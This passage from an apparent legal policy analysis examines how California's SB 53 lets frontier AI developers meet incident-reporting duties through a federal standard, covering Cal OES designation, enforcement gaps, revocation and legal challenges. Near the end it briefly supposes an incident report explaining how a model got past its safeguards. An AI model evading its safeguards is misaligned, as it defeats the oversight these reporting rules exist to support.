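Cal OES can reasonably argue that it may attach conditions to a designation, because it is free to refuse one. Subdivision (h) provides that the federal document "does not need to require" reports to California, but that wording applies to the federal document, not to what California may ask of developers.

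A developer that met the federal standard but sent no copy could reply that Cal OES had added a duty the Legislature left out. Subdivision (i) treats a developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and mentions no further condition. The developer's argument is probably the stronger one, because a California agency cannot use a regulation to change the statute it is implementing.

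A data-sharing agreement with the federal agency would be legally safer. It would impose nothing on developers, and Cal OES could decline to designate any standard until an agreement was in place. But the federal agency could refuse, or federal law could restrict what it shares. If the agency later ended the agreement, Cal OES could repeal its regulation but would have no duty to revoke the designation, because data sharing is not one of the conditions in subdivision (h).

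SB 53 exempts an incident report from public records requests if the developer submits it "pursuant to this section". A copy that a developer sends voluntarily might not qualify, and Cal OES would then need another legal ground to keep it confidential. A cautious developer might prefer not to send a copy that could become public.

The Legislature could resolve all of this by adding a sentence like New York's to the statute.

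### A federal standard could go unenforced

Subdivision (h) concerns the reporting standards that a federal document "imposes or states". It does not require the federal agency to look for missed reports or penalise anyone. A federal standard could therefore match California's on paper even if the agency responsible did very little to enforce it.

This has happened with other federal reporting duties. In March 2025, the US Treasury announced that it would not enforce penalties against US citizens or domestic companies under a rule requiring companies to report who owns them. The duty still legally applied to domestic companies for almost three weeks, until the Treasury issued a new rule exempting them.

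The best reply to the concern that the federal route weakens California's reporting duties is that California can itself enforce the federal standard against any developer that has declared its intent to follow it. The Attorney General would not need federal permission to sue.

The Attorney General would still need evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state AI laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. An equivalent federal standard could have the same gap. If nobody investigated a report for a year, the system logs showing what the model did might no longer exist.

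ARI warns that without mandatory outside checks, California may enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious cases". A developer that switched to a federal reporting duty that also lacked such checks would therefore escape little scrutiny.

Cal OES can protect itself by examining the federal agency's staff, budget and record before it designates anything. The statute doesn't require this review, but it gives Cal OES enough discretion to refuse a designation based on what it finds. Its position is weaker after a designation. If the federal agency stopped enforcing the rule without changing it, Cal OES could repeal the designation but would probably have no duty to, because the rule would still impose the same requirements.

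If the federal agency formally waived developers' duty to report, however, Cal OES could reasonably conclude that the rule no longer imposed a reporting requirement, and would then have to revoke the rule's designation.

### Cal OES could read equivalence generously

The words "substantially equivalent" leave room for judgement, especially if Cal OES compares the federal and state rules as a whole rather than element by element. Cal OES would have some reasons to be generous, since each developer that moved to the federal route would leave it fewer reports to review, and companies would probably press for a designation.

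Under Newsom, the political pressure has mostly been against weakening the reporting duties. In November he accused the federal government of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI, and in his September order he stated that federal action was not coming. But he leaves office in January 2027, and a designation would stay in force under later governors until Cal OES repealed it.

The main safeguard is the public rulemaking process, which would prevent Cal OES from quietly ignoring a missing category of incident. A lax designation would also be hard to reconcile with the portal page, where Cal OES repeats the Legislature's call for mandatory reporting.

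California's own rules have weaknesses that even a careful comparison with federal rules would not correct. ARI argues that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate as a federal framework" because it has no way to verify companies' commitments, no minimum standard for them, no quick way to update the law and no emergency response mechanism. A federal law that copied section 22757.13 word for word would pass the equivalence test with some of the same faults.

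Two of ARI's criticisms bear directly on incident reporting:

- A federal agency could learn of an imminent catastrophe and have no power to act on it. ARI wants any federal law to give experts the authority to respond.
- Congress can take years to amend a law, even when most people agree that it needs changing. ARI would therefore let a federal agency adjust which incidents developers must report.

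The second criticism has less force against the federal compliance route than against preemption. If Congress copied SB 53 and left state law in place, California could still widen its own definition of an incident.

### A standard could change after Cal OES designates it

Cal OES's duty to revoke a designation has no deadline, so developers could continue to rely on it after the federal agency had relaxed its rule.

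Repealing a regulation normally takes the same steps as adopting one. Public comment and legal review alone can take nearly three months, and Cal OES also needs time to notice the change, draft the repeal and answer comments. By comparison, the Treasury removed its reporting duty for domestic companies in less than three weeks.

Emergency rulemaking would be much faster, if Cal OES could justify it. An agency generally gives five working days' notice, and the Office of Administrative Law then has ten calendar days to decide.

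If the federal agency withdraws the standard, a developer that reports to nobody will struggle to claim deemed compliance, because there is no standard for it to meet. The Attorney General could argue that the ordinary 15-day duty applies again even before Cal OES revokes its regulation. The developer would point out that the statute protects it until that revocation.

A relaxed federal standard is more troublesome. If a 72-hour deadline becomes 45 days, a developer can meet it and still report a month later than California would allow. Tying the designation to the standard's original text would prevent this.

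As a safeguard, Cal OES could also write the regulation so that each designation expires after two years unless renewed, or lapses as soon as the federal agency amends the standard. The power to adopt a regulation should include the power to limit how long it lasts, though a developer might object that the statute mentions only revocation. No court has considered the point under SB 53.

### Who could challenge a designation?

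SB 53 has no special procedure for challenging Cal OES's decisions, so challengers would have to use California's general administrative law.

| Complaint | What a challenger could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES designated a standard that is too weak | Ask a court to declare the regulation invalid | The court may give weight to Cal OES's comparison |
| Cal OES accepts federal reports informally, without a regulation | Ask the Office of Administrative Law to decide whether this is an unlawful "underground regulation" | The office's decision does not bind a court |
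| Cal OES has not revoked a designation that no longer qualifies | Petition Cal OES, then ask a court to order revocation | Cal OES may insist that the standard still qualifies |
| The federal agency does not enforce the standard | Petition Cal OES to repeal the designation | Cal OES probably has no duty to repeal it |

The most likely challengers are advocacy groups, including Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored the bill. The Attorney General is unlikely to bring a challenge because that office normally defends state agencies in court.

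A challenge to a weak designation would probably depend on what "substantially equivalent" means. California courts interpret statutes for themselves but are more reluctant to overturn an agency's judgement on matters the Legislature left to it. A challenger would therefore have a stronger case arguing that the federal standard omitted a whole category of incident than arguing that a 20-day reporting deadline was too long.

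Someone challenging a failure to revoke would usually start by petitioning Cal OES, which would have 30 days to deny the petition with reasons or schedule a public hearing. If Cal OES refused, the challenger could seek a writ of mandate, a court order that compels an official to perform a legal duty. Challengers normally need a direct interest in the outcome, but courts can relax that rule when someone seeks to enforce an important public duty.

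The words "shall revoke" help the challenger only if the facts are clear. If the federal agency had repealed its standard, a court could order Cal OES to revoke the designation. If the agency had only extended a deadline, the court might order Cal OES to reconsider the comparison without telling it what to conclude.

A legislative committee can also ask the Office of Administrative Law for a priority review of an existing regulation. This could be quicker than a lawsuit, but the office would still review the regulation's legality, not its policy.

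In all these cases, poor wording in the federal standard would be easier to challenge than poor practice under it, because anyone can compare the standard with section 22757.13, but secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing which incidents developers reported.

A successful lawsuit might not help with past incidents. SB 53 has no provision for developers that relied on a designation a court later struck down. A court would probably hesitate to penalise a company for following a regulation that was in force at the time.

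### What would a single report save?

Supporters of the federal route can fairly argue that requiring two reports is not always better than requiring one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert study Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, called harmonisation across jurisdictions "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers". KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark calling federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations".

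California's four-item form takes little time to fill in. It is harder for developers to decide whether an event counts as an incident under two definitions and when each deadline starts to run, often while engineers are still trying to understand what went wrong. With a single standard, developers would do this legal analysis only once.

A federal recipient could also know things that California does not. Newsom's signing message accepted that AI oversight involves joint work with the federal government, particularly on national security. If someone stole a model's weights, for example, a federal agency might match the method to a foreign intelligence service. But Cal OES can already forward the reports it receives to federal agencies.

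The argument about sensitive material follows from the statute, although no source applies it to this clause. A detailed report might explain how a model got past its safeguards, and each office that stores a copy is another target for attackers. SB 53's limits on sharing reports reflect the same concern.

But California does not ask for that much detail. A developer could give the federal agency a full technical account and send Cal OES only the four basic items. Cal OES would then know that an incident had happened and could ask the federal agency for more, without storing instructions an attacker could use.
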